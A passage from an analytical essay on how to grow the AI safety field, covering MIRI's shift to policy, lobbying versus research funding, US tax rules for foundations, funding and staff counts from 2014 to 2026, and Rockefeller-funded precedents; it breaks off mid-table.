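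The answer changes if the way a movement grows affects its eventual size. Suppose a movement will reach a million people, and a controversial campaign would bring in 300 recruits now but permanently put off 1% of potential supporters. Today that 1% is only 100 people, so the campaign initially gains more people than it loses. It also brings growth forward by a month, which adds about 82,500 years of work. But once the movement reaches its full size, it will have 10,000 fewer people. Over the next twenty years, that means 200,000 fewer years of work, more than twice the gain.

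Small differences in reputation can matter this much because most supporters of an unusual cause come from the extreme end of public opinion. In a population of a billion with normally distributed opinions, about 72,000 people are at least 3.8 standard deviations more favourable than average. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 adds another 35,000.

All this assumes a long future. Suppose instead that the movement in the last example keeps gaining 10 people a day and that only the next five years matter. The 300 recruits then contribute 1,500 years of work, while the loss of 1% of supporters removes about 960. On these assumptions, the campaign does more good than harm for any deadline shorter than about eleven years. Cotton-Barratt likewise argues that spreading awareness should come first if early work is much more valuable than later work, if a movement's eventual size is fixed, if nearly everyone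 who hears of it will join, or if opinions are very hard to change. He recommends more care where people take their opinions from those around them, where the eventual size could vary widely, or where the work needs political consensus. AI policy clearly needs such consensus, even with a short deadline.

In a foreword added in 2017, he said he had not accounted for the difficulty of coordinating a larger movement. Doubling a movement's size may produce much less than twice the value, and for some problems the best community may be quite small. This difficulty depends on size, so a movement that grew slowly would eventually face it too.

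Cotton-Barratt thought in 2015 that efforts to reduce existential risk lacked credible work more than publicity. He advised people to choose projects that clearly helped, even over projects with a larger immediate effect, because credible results would draw in more support later. This approach gives up some work now for more work later, so it is worthwhile only if the people it attracts have time to do that work.

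## The case that a short deadline leaves no time to build a field

Some people who expect advanced AI within a few years think donors should spend little on training researchers, because research fields mature slowly and many newcomers would begin useful work too late. They would rather fund political action, public argument, or research by existing experts.

They accept Oehlsen's deadline but reject her conclusion, because they doubt that a larger research field is the right response at all. By contrast, Oehlsen and the critics of fast growth disagree about how quickly to enlarge the field. If the field will run out of time anyway, dilution and groupthink also matter less, since it has little to lose.

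### MIRI's change of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the clearest example, because it had once tried to build the field. From 2013 it did theoretical research and tried to give alignment work outside MIRI a good start. In 2017 it turned to more engineering-heavy research. Three years later Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this research had "largely failed" and that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue.

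At the start of 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said he and his colleagues had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hope that governments might act. GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and the public had also been more receptive to their warnings than they expected. When *TIME* published Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it looked better to him than any other plan he knew of.

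MIRI's timelines were not unusually short. A poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023 found a median forecast of nine years until artificial general intelligence, or about 2032. That is within a year of the Metaculus forecast when Berger and Oehlsen argued for rapid growth. MIRI and Coefficient Giving therefore seem to disagree less about the date than about how much research alignment needs. Soares and Yudkowsky think people should find ways to enhance their intelligence before they attempt alignment. On that view, even 20 years might be too short. A commenter who defended MIRI's strategy acknowledged that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time.

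Another commenter disputed that premise, saying that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them thought alike. The commenter thought a breakthrough in alignment might come as suddenly as Einstein's did in physics, after physicists with the wrong concepts had spent decades looking for the ether. Great discoveries look sudden partly because we remember the successes, and Darwin, whom the commenter also cited, worked on his theory for about twenty years before publishing it. But the small number of attempts is a good reason not to call the problem hopeless. MIRI's failures are better evidence about its own approaches than about what a larger and more varied field could do.

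MIRI's new aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It chose to be blunt because many organisations were already seeking compromises, and it expected the usual political process to weaken most legislation until it was useless. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. By the end of that year MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff and a governance team that had drafted an international agreement, but it did only a little alignment research. Members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, although MIRI admitted that it did not yet know how much action would follow.

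According to MIRI, AI chief executives and over a thousand employees have since called for a potential slowdown of the industry. Nobody can say how much MIRI contributed to this, because several alarming incidents with AI systems happened in the same period.

MIRI changed direction without growing much. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, similar to recent years. That may change, because Dustin Moskovitz has since given it $10 million, although his foundation had earlier stopped funding organisations like it. His gift and others roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

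### Lobbying instead of research

In spring 2026 a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, urged donors to move money from research charities to lobbying groups. The post, *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, argues that safety research helps only if AI companies use it, and that competition discourages them from adopting anything slow or expensive. It adds that laws can compel companies to adopt safety measures, and can also slow the race and give researchers more time.

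The post's other main argument is that donors neglect lobbying. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave nearly $40 million to the training programme MATS and over $36 million to Redwood Research. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, which the post describes as the biggest safety group of its kind, spent $310,000 on lobbying that year, while eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million.

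These figures exaggerate the gap. The $105 million appears to cover everything the companies lobbied about, from taxes to privacy. OpenAI spent $2.99 million. The author found only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025, but did so by searching for the word "policy". A commenter quickly named several more. The author admitted the search was crude, but replied that the additional recipients all seemed to be charities, which can do little lobbying.

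The post cites Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, as evidence that lobbying works. Nvidia spent $4.95 million on federal lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as the year before. The Trump administration then let it sell more powerful chips to China, and Congress dropped a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. The lobbying may have helped, but Nvidia is also one of the world's most valuable companies, and politicians would probably have listened to it anyway, so a safety group with the same budget might achieve much less.

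This argument depends less on a short deadline than MIRI's does, because companies could ignore voluntary advice as easily in 2040 as in 2026. Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning, relied on both arguments. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he thought it disturbingly likely that superintelligence would arrive before researchers had solved alignment. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, he stressed that policy and advocacy were much more neglected than technical research.

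Neglect can end quickly, though. Public First Action, a safety group that can lobby freely, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its affiliated campaign groups had by then spent $16.6 million on congressional races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). More followed in the autumn, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026). An extra dollar for politics probably achieves less now than it did when the post appeared.

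Most of the Republicans backed by the other side's AI super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections) lost in November, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). But the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so some of these candidates might have lost anyway. Before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described a backlash against AI in both parties. If public opinion mattered more than either side's money, the result is more encouraging for MIRI's kind of public argument than for political spending.

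### Why foundation money favours research

American tax law makes it easier for foundations to fund research than lobbying or campaigning. Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may do limited lobbying but may not take part in election campaigns, and donors can deduct gifts to them. Groups under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit and do some campaigning, but gifts to them are not deductible.

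Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, face stricter rules than other charities. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* lists lobbying and attempts to influence a particular election among the spending subject to a penalty tax. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Taxes on taxable expenditures*, the foundation owes 20% of the amount spent, and managers who knowingly agreed to the spending also owe tax. The IRS exempts nonpartisan analysis, study and research from the lobbying rules, so a foundation can pay someone to study how governments might track AI chips, but it can't pay someone to ask senators to vote for a bill on the subject without owing the tax.

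Foundations have more room than this suggests. Alliance for Justice's *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change* describes two kinds of grant they can make to public charities that lobby:

- A general support grant, which the charity may spend as it likes. IRS's *General support grants to public charities* confirms that the foundation owes no tax if it did not earmark the money for lobbying.
- A project grant no larger than the part of the project's budget that isn't for lobbying. If a project costs $1 million and $200,000 of that is for lobbying, the foundation can give up to $800,000.

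Neither route works for a 501(c)(4) group, which may not use a private foundation's grant to lobby.

Individuals can give freely to such groups, but they lose the tax deduction. The EA Forum post gives the example of a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity. Federal tax relief reduces the donor's cost to $658,750, so for the same cost the donor could give only $658,750 to a lobbying group. Lobbying would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. Since 2026, donors get no deduction on the first 0.5% of income they give away, so an engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 pays the same whether the gift goes to a charity or a lobbying group.

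The law probably explains only part of the tilt towards research. Dickens replied to the post that charities which campaign publicly about AI risk are also short of money, although foundations may legally fund them. He thinks most big funders dislike this kind of advocacy. According to Alliance for Justice, many foundations forbid public charities to lobby with their grants, even though the law does not require this restriction. A determined funder can also set up a separate body to lobby. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which still uses Coefficient Giving's old name, filed two lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026, each for $110,000, according to Legis1, which covers Congress. Neither report lists the subject of the lobbying.

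### Does political action still need a research field?

Governments that want to regulate AI need people who know how to do it. Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, disagreed with its new strategy in a note to the announcement. She thought the case for regulation most needed strong technical evidence that would persuade government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies. Regulators also had no sound way to measure whether a system was safe enough, and she wanted MIRI to help find one.

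MIRI has since moved some way towards her position. Its governance team studies questions such as how to monitor AI chips and make that monitoring tamper-proof, and it had six papers accepted for a single conference, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). It has also begun to train newcomers. *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (2025) offered eight weeks of research in early 2026 with a stipend of $1,200 a week. MIRI had lost hope in alignment research, but it was now doing some field-building in a different subject, on a small scale.

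Political work is also short of people. In 2024 MIRI named staffing as the main obstacle to its communications plans, because few candidates wrote well, argued carefully and shared its outlook. But some of the necessary skill already exists outside AI safety. One person who commented on the EA Forum post had five or six years of lobbying experience in Britain and found hardly any jobs in the field to apply for. With funding, such a person could be at work within months. That supports hiring experienced people from politics and government, and perhaps training a few dozen AI policy specialists, more than it supports training hundreds of technical researchers.

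A treaty would make those researchers more valuable. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose halting dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Someone would have to work out how to remove those risks and help governments judge whether they were gone. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI hoped for a halt lasting "a very long time", which would be long enough to train several generations of researchers.

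The organisation in the earlier example needs a year to hire and then works until transformative AI arrives. With four years left, it does three years of work. If a treaty delayed AI by ten years, it would do 13. Even a 10% chance of such a treaty adds one year of expected work, an increase of a third. But a treaty also makes haste less important. Founding the organisation two years late would reduce its work by only 15% with a treaty, compared with two-thirds without one. A donor who was confident of a long pause could therefore fund political work first and build the field afterwards. If the pause were short or fragile, however, only researchers who were already trained could make full use of it.

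Short timelines may also be wrong. One MIRI researcher in the 2023 poll expected AI to take 52 years. If it does, a person trained in 2026 could contribute for a whole career, whereas money spent on the 2026 elections would help only through whatever laws or allies it had won. One commenter on MIRI's strategy also feared that if alignment appeared to go well for a few years, people who had publicly insisted on its difficulty would lose the credibility they needed to warn of anything else.

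Paying established experts to do research depends less on predicting when advanced AI will arrive, because they can start soon and keep working if it arrives later than expected. Coefficient Giving partly took this approach with its grant to Resolution, although experienced researchers are already scarce.

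## AI safety since 2015 in money, people and organisations

AI safety has no official statistics. People in the field have estimated its size from grant databases, staff pages and guesswork, and they have defined the field differently. Their estimates still broadly agree that donors' money has grown much faster than the number of people since 2024, and that most of the organisations are less than five years old.

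### Donations from 2014 to 2026

Four sources cover most of the period. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimated what donors in the effective altruism movement gave. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, by Stephen McAleese, totalled the grants of the main AI safety funds. Coefficient Giving has published totals for its own technical safety, security and field-building grants from 2024 onwards.

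| Year | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by organisations working explicitly on the problem | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Same | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Same | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2017 | $9.1 million | Same, but a forecast | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2019 | $40 million | Donations from effective altruists | 80,000 Hours |
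| 2023 | About $80 million | Grants by three large funds | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| 2024 | $168 million | One funder's commitments | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | Same | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Same, expected total | Coefficient Giving |

In 2014 nearly all the work took place at two organisations, MIRI and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and the institute's grants set off much of the growth in 2016. The Centre for Effective Altruism tried to count money in the year it was spent, so it assumed that the institute's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016 and most of the rest later. Counting Musk's gift in 2015 would have quadrupled that year's total.

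The Centre published its $9 million figure for the field's 2017 spending in February of that year and called it "a very loose guess", but later writers often quote it as what the field actually spent. The same article also gives $10.5 million, mostly because its charts include $1 million for rationality training that its table leaves out.

The $40 million for 2019 is partly an average, because Open Philanthropy often paid for three or more years at once and 80,000 Hours averaged its grants over 2017 to 2019. 80,000 Hours then guessed that smaller donors gave $30 million a year to all long-term causes and to building the movement, and assigned a share of that to AI. It left out donors who did not give as part of effective altruism, and also AI companies, which the Centre had included. The rise from $9 million to $40 million is about 110% a year, but the two figures were calculated so differently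 that this rate means little.

Growth then seems to have slowed. In 2023, by McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4 million. If those sums are comparable with the 2019 estimate, donations grew by only 19% a year from 2019 to 2023. They may have peaked in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, awarded about $32 million to AI safety between February and August. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and some of the money may never have reached the recipients.

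McAleese's yearly totals leave out a gift of $665 million in cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. The gift was larger than all the AI safety grants ever made by the four funds just mentioned, combined. The institute has been slow to spend it, so it did little for the field's researchers at the time. One reader of McAleese's overview expected the institute to spend well under $30 million in 2024.

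### Three figures for one funder in one year

Estimates of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2024 range from $28 million to $168 million, and they may all be correct.

The lowest figure comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, published in late October 2024. It uses the public list of grants filed under risks from advanced AI and excludes policy grants, identified mostly by their names. Two months of the year remained, and at the same pace the full-year total would have been about $34 million.

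Berger put the full-year total for technical safety research at roughly $50 million. Grants made late in the year, or slow to appear in the database, could explain the difference. The database also generally left out money that other donors gave on the organisation's advice. Those donors supplied about 15% of all the money the organisation raised or directed in 2024, across all causes.

The highest figure, $168 million, also includes security and field-building. A separate team funds courses, career advice and mentoring, and most of its work would not have appeared in the October analysis, which covered only grants filed under AI risk. If the $50 million and the $168 million use the same definition of technical research, more than two-thirds of the larger sum went to other work. Oehlsen does not mention policy research when describing the total, so it isn't clear whether the total includes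 it.

The funder's giving roughly doubled in a year, measured by its own consistent definition. Comparing the $28 million with the $351 million for 2025 would wrongly suggest that it grew more than twelvefold.

The definition of AI safety can affect whether funding appears to have risen or fallen, as well as by how much. In the October analysis, technical grants excluding those for testing and benchmarking AI systems fell from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024. Much of the money had moved to benchmarks, which accounted for 68% of the technical grants in the analysis. Researchers seeking grants to make AI systems safer, rather than to measure what they could do, may well have found less money available in 2024 than in 2022.

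The figures for 2025 and 2026 have the same problem on a smaller scale. Public grants from Coefficient Giving's two most relevant funds add up to about $400 million for 2025, but its own total is $351 million. In a spring hiring notice, Coefficient Giving (2026) expected to grant around $1 billion that year for AI safety and preventing catastrophic biological risks combined. By September it expected to grant more than $1 billion for AI alone, and had already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity.

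### Commitments and spending

According to the funder's own totals, its giving grew by 109% in 2025 and will grow by at least 185% in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

These are commitments, so they overstate how fast researchers' budgets are growing. The grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI, for example, add $138 million to the total but raise yearly spending by only about $58 million, because they cover two and three years. If grantees spent each commitment evenly over three years, starting in the year of the grant, they would spend about $506 million in 2026. That is half the headline sum, but much more than the field had in 2023.

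### Other donors, companies and governments

The other funders are growing too. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million, the Swiss foundation Macroscopic Ventures about $30 million, Schmidt Sciences $10 million and the crowdfunding platform Manifund $6 million. Coefficient Giving supplied $351 million, a little over 70% of the six funders' total of about $490 million.

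In 2026, the same five funders and three new ones may give about $780 million, on top of $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's share would then fall to about 56%, even though its own giving would nearly triple. This would ease the worry that one donor's growth must crowd out other opinions.

But most of the expected increase is uncertain. Longview's $350 million is double the rise in its published total over the first half of the year. Another $250 million is expected from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI that gave nothing in this area in 2025. Its programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so much of its money may fall outside the narrow definition of AI safety. Macroscopic plans to give $100 million. Some funders also pass money to one another, so some of it is counted twice in the sum.

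AI companies also fund safety research, but they rarely publish how much they spend. McAleese estimated the amount by multiplying the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover overheads. The estimate for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The teams have since grown, and applying the same cost per person to McAleese's team sizes for 2025 gives about $48 million. Both estimates are probably too low, because large companies can spend far more than nonprofits on computing. Even so, donors' share of the field's money appears to have risen, since company spending was equal to about 40% of donations in 2023 and about 10% in 2025.

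Governments have put large sums into AI safety, but these are hard to separate from their other AI spending. Britain announced £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI models, the forerunner of its AI Security Institute. That is more than the three funds in the table gave worldwide that year, although the taskforce did not have to spend it all in one year. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. British research councils offered £117 million for doctoral training in AI, but "responsible and trustworthy AI" was one of many topics, alongside health, farming and defence.

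Universities' contribution is the hardest to estimate. McAleese estimates that academic funders other than effective altruists contribute between $220,000 and $64 million a year, depending on how much ordinary computer science is included. The best guess was $1 million, before adding the National Science Foundation's programme. If most research on making AI systems robust or understandable is counted, one could reasonably conclude that academia contributes about as much as the donors do.

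### How many people work on AI safety?

McAleese also made the most detailed counts of the workforce. The first, in 2022, found about 300 full-time equivalents in technical work and 100 in non-technical work. The second, in September 2025, found about 600 and 500. The total therefore rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or 40% a year:

(1,100 / 400)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.40

But McAleese also fitted a growth curve to the technical staff numbers from 2010 to 2025 and got only 21% a year.

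The figures differ partly because the 40% includes non-technical staff, whose number apparently grew by 71% a year, while technical staff grew by 26%. The 21% also covers a longer period, including the slow years before 2020.

The rest comes from how McAleese estimated past staff numbers. The 2025 count uses an estimate of each organisation's current staff and assumes it had employed that many ever since it opened. Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in the data, so the curve includes 30 there from 2010 onwards. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated at the time that DeepMind had three or four at the end of 2016, most of whom had just arrived, and that OpenAI had about one, compared with 15 in the later data. Inflated early numbers make growth look slower than it was. When readers pointed out the problem, McAleese agreed that the estimate of about 50 people in 2015 was too high.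 One reader who had been in the field then remembered at most 30.

The 2022 count assumed instead that each organisation had grown steadily from nothing, which gave a growth rate of 28% a year and a forecast of 484 technical staff in 2025. McAleese found 620, or 604 in a revised version. The field may have grown faster than expected, but McAleese had also found more organisations to count, which would have raised the total even without any hiring.

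This second effect is large for non-technical work. The groups on the 2025 list that already existed at the end of 2022 employ about 290 people, nearly three times McAleese's total for the whole non-technical field in 2022. Some of them hired a lot between the two counts. Others were missing from the first count, or McAleese counted their staff more generously the second time. The count for Cambridge University's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence rose from about 4 people to 25. A researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of the 25 worked on risks from advanced AI, which would be about 6.

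The 40% growth rate is probably too high, because the second count was broader than the first. A rough correction is to use the 2025 list for both dates, with each organisation's current staff. On that basis, the organisations that existed at the end of 2022 had about 690 technical and non-technical staff, against 1,100 for the full list in 2025, which is growth of 17% a year. This rate is probably too low, because it accounts for new organisations but not for hiring at existing ones. Ryan Kidd's figure of 25% for working researchers lies between the two.

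### Objections to the count

McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites, LinkedIn pages and published work. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI thought McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many academics work on safety without using the label, and the list lacked several Chinese groups, including some that do use it. It also gave the researcher's own centre 10 technical staff instead of about 18. McAleese accepted that the total was only a proxy and considered adding a category for people outside these organisations.

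Others thought the counts for company teams were too low. One reader said DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the data. McAleese had included only teams working full-time on safety or on understanding how models work internally, and conceded that this might miss many employees who spend part of their time on such work.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had gone up between the two counts. If McAleese keeps finding people who have been in the field for years, the current total is probably too low as well, and the true figure for 2025 is perhaps 50% to 100% higher, at around 1,650 to 2,200 people. Overcounting at broad institutes such as the Leverhulme Centre is unlikely to offset this, because those institutes are a fairly small part of the list.

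Other methods produce very different estimates. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. Its earlier analysis, based on a survey of effective altruists, put the number of people working on AI in 2019 at about 430, when estimates of full-time technical researchers were nearer 50. Survey respondents describe their own work, so surveys include students and part-timers whom a count of staff would miss. Researchers also choose the labels on their own Google Scholar profiles. The number using "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, but some of them may just have adopted a newly fashionable term.

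By McAleese's numbers, about 1,100 people work on making AI safe, enough to fill about three transatlantic flights rather than the one Olson suggested might hold them all. About 135 of them work for governments, at the British AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Donors don't pay their salaries, so dividing donations by all 1,100 understates the money available per person whom donors do support.

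McAleese's second count came before the large grants of 2026 could affect hiring. Training has expanded since then. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's total for the whole field in 2025. But most fellowships last only a few months, and some people complete more than one, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many fellows will have jobs in the field a year later.

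### New organisations

McAleese's two lists also give the year each organisation started. The technical list has 70 entries, but Apart Research appears twice, so the table below includes 69 organisations from that list.

| Year started | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | 5 | 6 |
| 2016 | 5 | 2 |
| 2017 | 1 | 2 |
| 2018 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 0 | 3 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
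| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 69 | 45 |

Six technical groups started from 2017 to 2020, an average of 1.5 a year. From 2021 to 2024 the average was 12 a year, eight times as high. Non-technical groups followed a little later. Of the 45 non-technical groups, 18 started in 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject. Several governments set up their own bodies in those two years.

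The growth rate again depends on the starting point. The number of active technical groups rose from 10 at the end of 2016 to 61 at the end of 2024, after three closures. That is 25% a year, close to the 24% that McAleese got by fitting a curve. Growth was 40% a year from the end of 2020, when there were 16 groups, but 25% a year from the end of 2022, because the number of groups founded each year was no longer rising much while the total kept growing. If 12 groups a year continue to open, the total will grow by about 20% in the first year and by a smaller percentage each year after that. Project Tailwind is an attempt to increase the number founded each year again.

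Of the 66 technical groups active in September 2025, 38 had five people or fewer, and several were a single researcher. The five largest were the AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Apart Research, the testing organisation METR and Google DeepMind, which together employed about 30% of the technical staff. This ranking and share assume that Apart Research had 40 people, the larger of its two listed sizes. Groups that started in 2021 or later employed nearly four-fifths of the technical staff. Some of these people had already worked on AI safety elsewhere, so they were slightly more experienced than the age of their organisations would suggest.

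OpenAI and Google DeepMind are dated from the founding of the company, not of its safety team. MIRI counts as one of the three closures because it gave up most of its technical research in 2024, and it appears on the non-technical list as a new organisation. Five other organisations are also on both lists, so adding the two totals would count some organisations twice.

A list compiled in 2025 will also miss many groups that opened and closed before then. The Centre for Effective Altruism counted more than 50 organisations with AI safety programmes in 2016, many of them university teams with grants from the Future of Life Institute. McAleese's lists have 18 entries from that year or earlier. Starting from the Centre's 50, the number of organisations would have grown by only about 9% a year until 2025. That is surely too low, because a university team with a two-year grant is not equivalent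 to a permanent institute, but the true growth rate since 2016 may well be below 25%.

### Money has grown faster than staff

Even with generous allowances for error, the workforce has not kept up with the money. Donations rose from about $40 million in 2019 to $490 million in 2025, or 52% a year, which is faster than any of the estimates for staff. The gap has since widened. Coefficient Giving's commitments will have grown by about 144% a year between 2024 and 2026. If the workforce grew by 40% a year over the same period, commitments per person would rise by about 74% a year:

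2.44 / 1.40 − 1 ≈ 0.74

With Kidd's 25% for the workforce, commitments per person would nearly double every year.

Some of that money pays for computing and higher salaries instead of more people. The Centre for Effective Altruism noted in 2017 that a researcher who moves from a nonprofit to a leading AI company can cost about ten times as much. Coefficient Giving's commitments per person would therefore be rising even if no organisation had vacancies.

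The rest will pay for people the grantees have not yet hired. Resolution, for example, has its $160 million grant but is taking two years to build up its staff. The 2026 funding total includes the whole grant, but most of the new staff will not appear in workforce counts until 2027 or 2028.

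## How fast social science, molecular biology and area studies were built

The Rockefeller charities kept careful accounts, so much of the money behind these three fields is easy to trace. Nobody recorded how many researchers worked full-time in any of the fields, and the nearest substitutes are counts of fellowships, university teachers and members of scholarly societies. All sums here are in dollars of the time.

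### Social science: a burst of seven years

John D. Rockefeller set up the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial in 1918 to honour his late wife, and gave it about $74 million over the next decade. At first it was a conventional charity that supported Baptist churches and large organisations such as the Salvation Army. Ruml turned it towards social science when he became director in 1922. He wrote his main strategy memorandum that September, and by January 1923 the Memorial was supporting new research centres, although he and his staff of young PhDs kept producing reports about the field until 1924.

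According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Memorial appropriated about $40 million in all, and over half of that supported social science research. That is at least $20 million in seven years, or nearly $3 million a year. These were the main recipients:

| Recipient | Grants from the Memorial |
|---|---|
| University of Chicago | $3.4 million |
| Brookings Institution | $2.8 million |
| Social Science Research Council | $2.7 million |
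| Columbia University | $1.4 million |
| London School of Economics | $1.25 million |
| Harvard University | $1.2 million |

The six together received $12.75 million, probably more than half of the Memorial's money for social science. Some grants were for things that can use up a large sum without requiring new researchers. For example, $1.1 million paid for a research building at Chicago, and part of the London grant went into the school's endowment.

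The Memorial founded most of its organisations inside existing universities. *Research Centres*, a chapter in a 2014 history of Rockefeller support for social science, lists five centres that the Memorial helped to create between January 1923 and January 1929. The London centre concentrated on economics, Chicago's on city life and North Carolina's on race relations. Columbia's studied how law and politics overlapped with other social sciences, and Harvard's studied industrial psychology. The Memorial also created child-study institutes at about six universities. Lawrence Frank, who had joined its staff after surveying the field, was behind these because he thought such research would help families as well as science. With the Social Science Research Council, that makes about twelve new organisations in seven years, or 1.7 a year.

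The Council served partly to distribute foundation money. Charles Merriam, the president of the American Political Science Association, had proposed it, and Ruml worked with him to establish it in 1923. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, its small staff did no research but assembled committees of prominent scholars from seven disciplines and awarded fellowships and grants. Some of the committees drew up research agendas. A foundation with few officers could therefore support many individual researchers without judging each one itself.

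There is no good figure for how many people the Memorial brought into social science. The Memorial paid for 165 foreign fellows between 1924 and 1928, about 33 a year, as well as American fellows. At Chicago it supported the research of Merriam and the sociologists Robert Park and Ernest Burgess throughout the 1920s, but all three were already established there. Ruml wanted more fieldwork and statistics, so much of the money probably changed what existing social scientists did, which a headcount would not measure.

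Ruml also had to decide how involved in politics the Memorial should be. A federal commission had investigated the Rockefellers' philanthropy in the previous decade, and his staff feared that critics would accuse them of partisanship. He drew up twelve principles, six of them meant to keep the Memorial out of political fights. The first ruled out grants to groups whose main purpose was to advocate particular laws. A century later, the EA Forum post that urged AI safety donors to move from research to lobbying argued against much the same policy.

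The burst of spending ended while the Memorial still had money. In 1927 Raymond Fosdick began to reorganise the overlapping Rockefeller charities, and some trustees complained about Ruml's independence and free spending. A committee recommended in May 1928 that the Memorial close as a separate body, and its merger with the Rockefeller Foundation was approved in January 1929. More than $17 million of the remaining money went to projects in memory of Laura Spelman Rockefeller, and another $10 million created a fund for public administration that lasted twenty years. Because the trustees' complaints were about how Ruml spent money, they are weak evidence that social science had received more than it could use.

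### Molecular biology: a small budget for a long time

Warren Weaver's programme was much slower. He described it shortly before he retired, in "A Quarter Century in the Natural Sciences", a retrospective in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958*. When he arrived in 1932, the Foundation's science division had roughly $2 million a year to cover all the sciences except medicine, worldwide.

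By then, three Rockefeller boards had given nearly $44 million to the natural sciences. Almost 40% of it was general support, often for buildings or endowments. Where the boards had specified a field, the physical sciences had received nearly four times as much as biology. Weaver thought physics and chemistry would keep advancing without special help. Living things were harder to study, because many variables affect one another and a scientist can rarely hold all but two of them constant. He wanted physicists, chemists and mathematicians to apply their instruments and methods to the study of living things.

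The trustees adopted this policy in 1933. Earlier officers had mostly looked for outstanding scientists and institutions, with less regard for subject. From then on, officers were to choose the field first and then look for outstanding people within it. According to the policy statement, the Foundation's money would otherwise "lose significance through scattering". The policy also set aside a small part of the budget for unforeseeable opportunities.

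The Foundation made exceptions only for projects of unusual quality that were so distinctive that approving one would not oblige it to approve others like it. In 1940 it made an exception for a large cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles. Choosing a few fields also meant passing over others that may have deserved more, such as meteorology. Weaver saw that the subject was weak in the United States and that important advances were possible, but he failed to persuade the trustees to make it even a minor programme. They approved only modest grants, and he later judged the effort much less successful than similar support for applied mathematics.

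#### What the accounts include

The Rockefeller Foundation appropriated $88.3 million under the whole programme from the start of 1932 to the end of 1958. Agriculture took about 32% of this and a virus programme 5.5%. Experimental biology, the part that matters here, received $48.9 million:

| Part of experimental biology | Amount |
|---|---|
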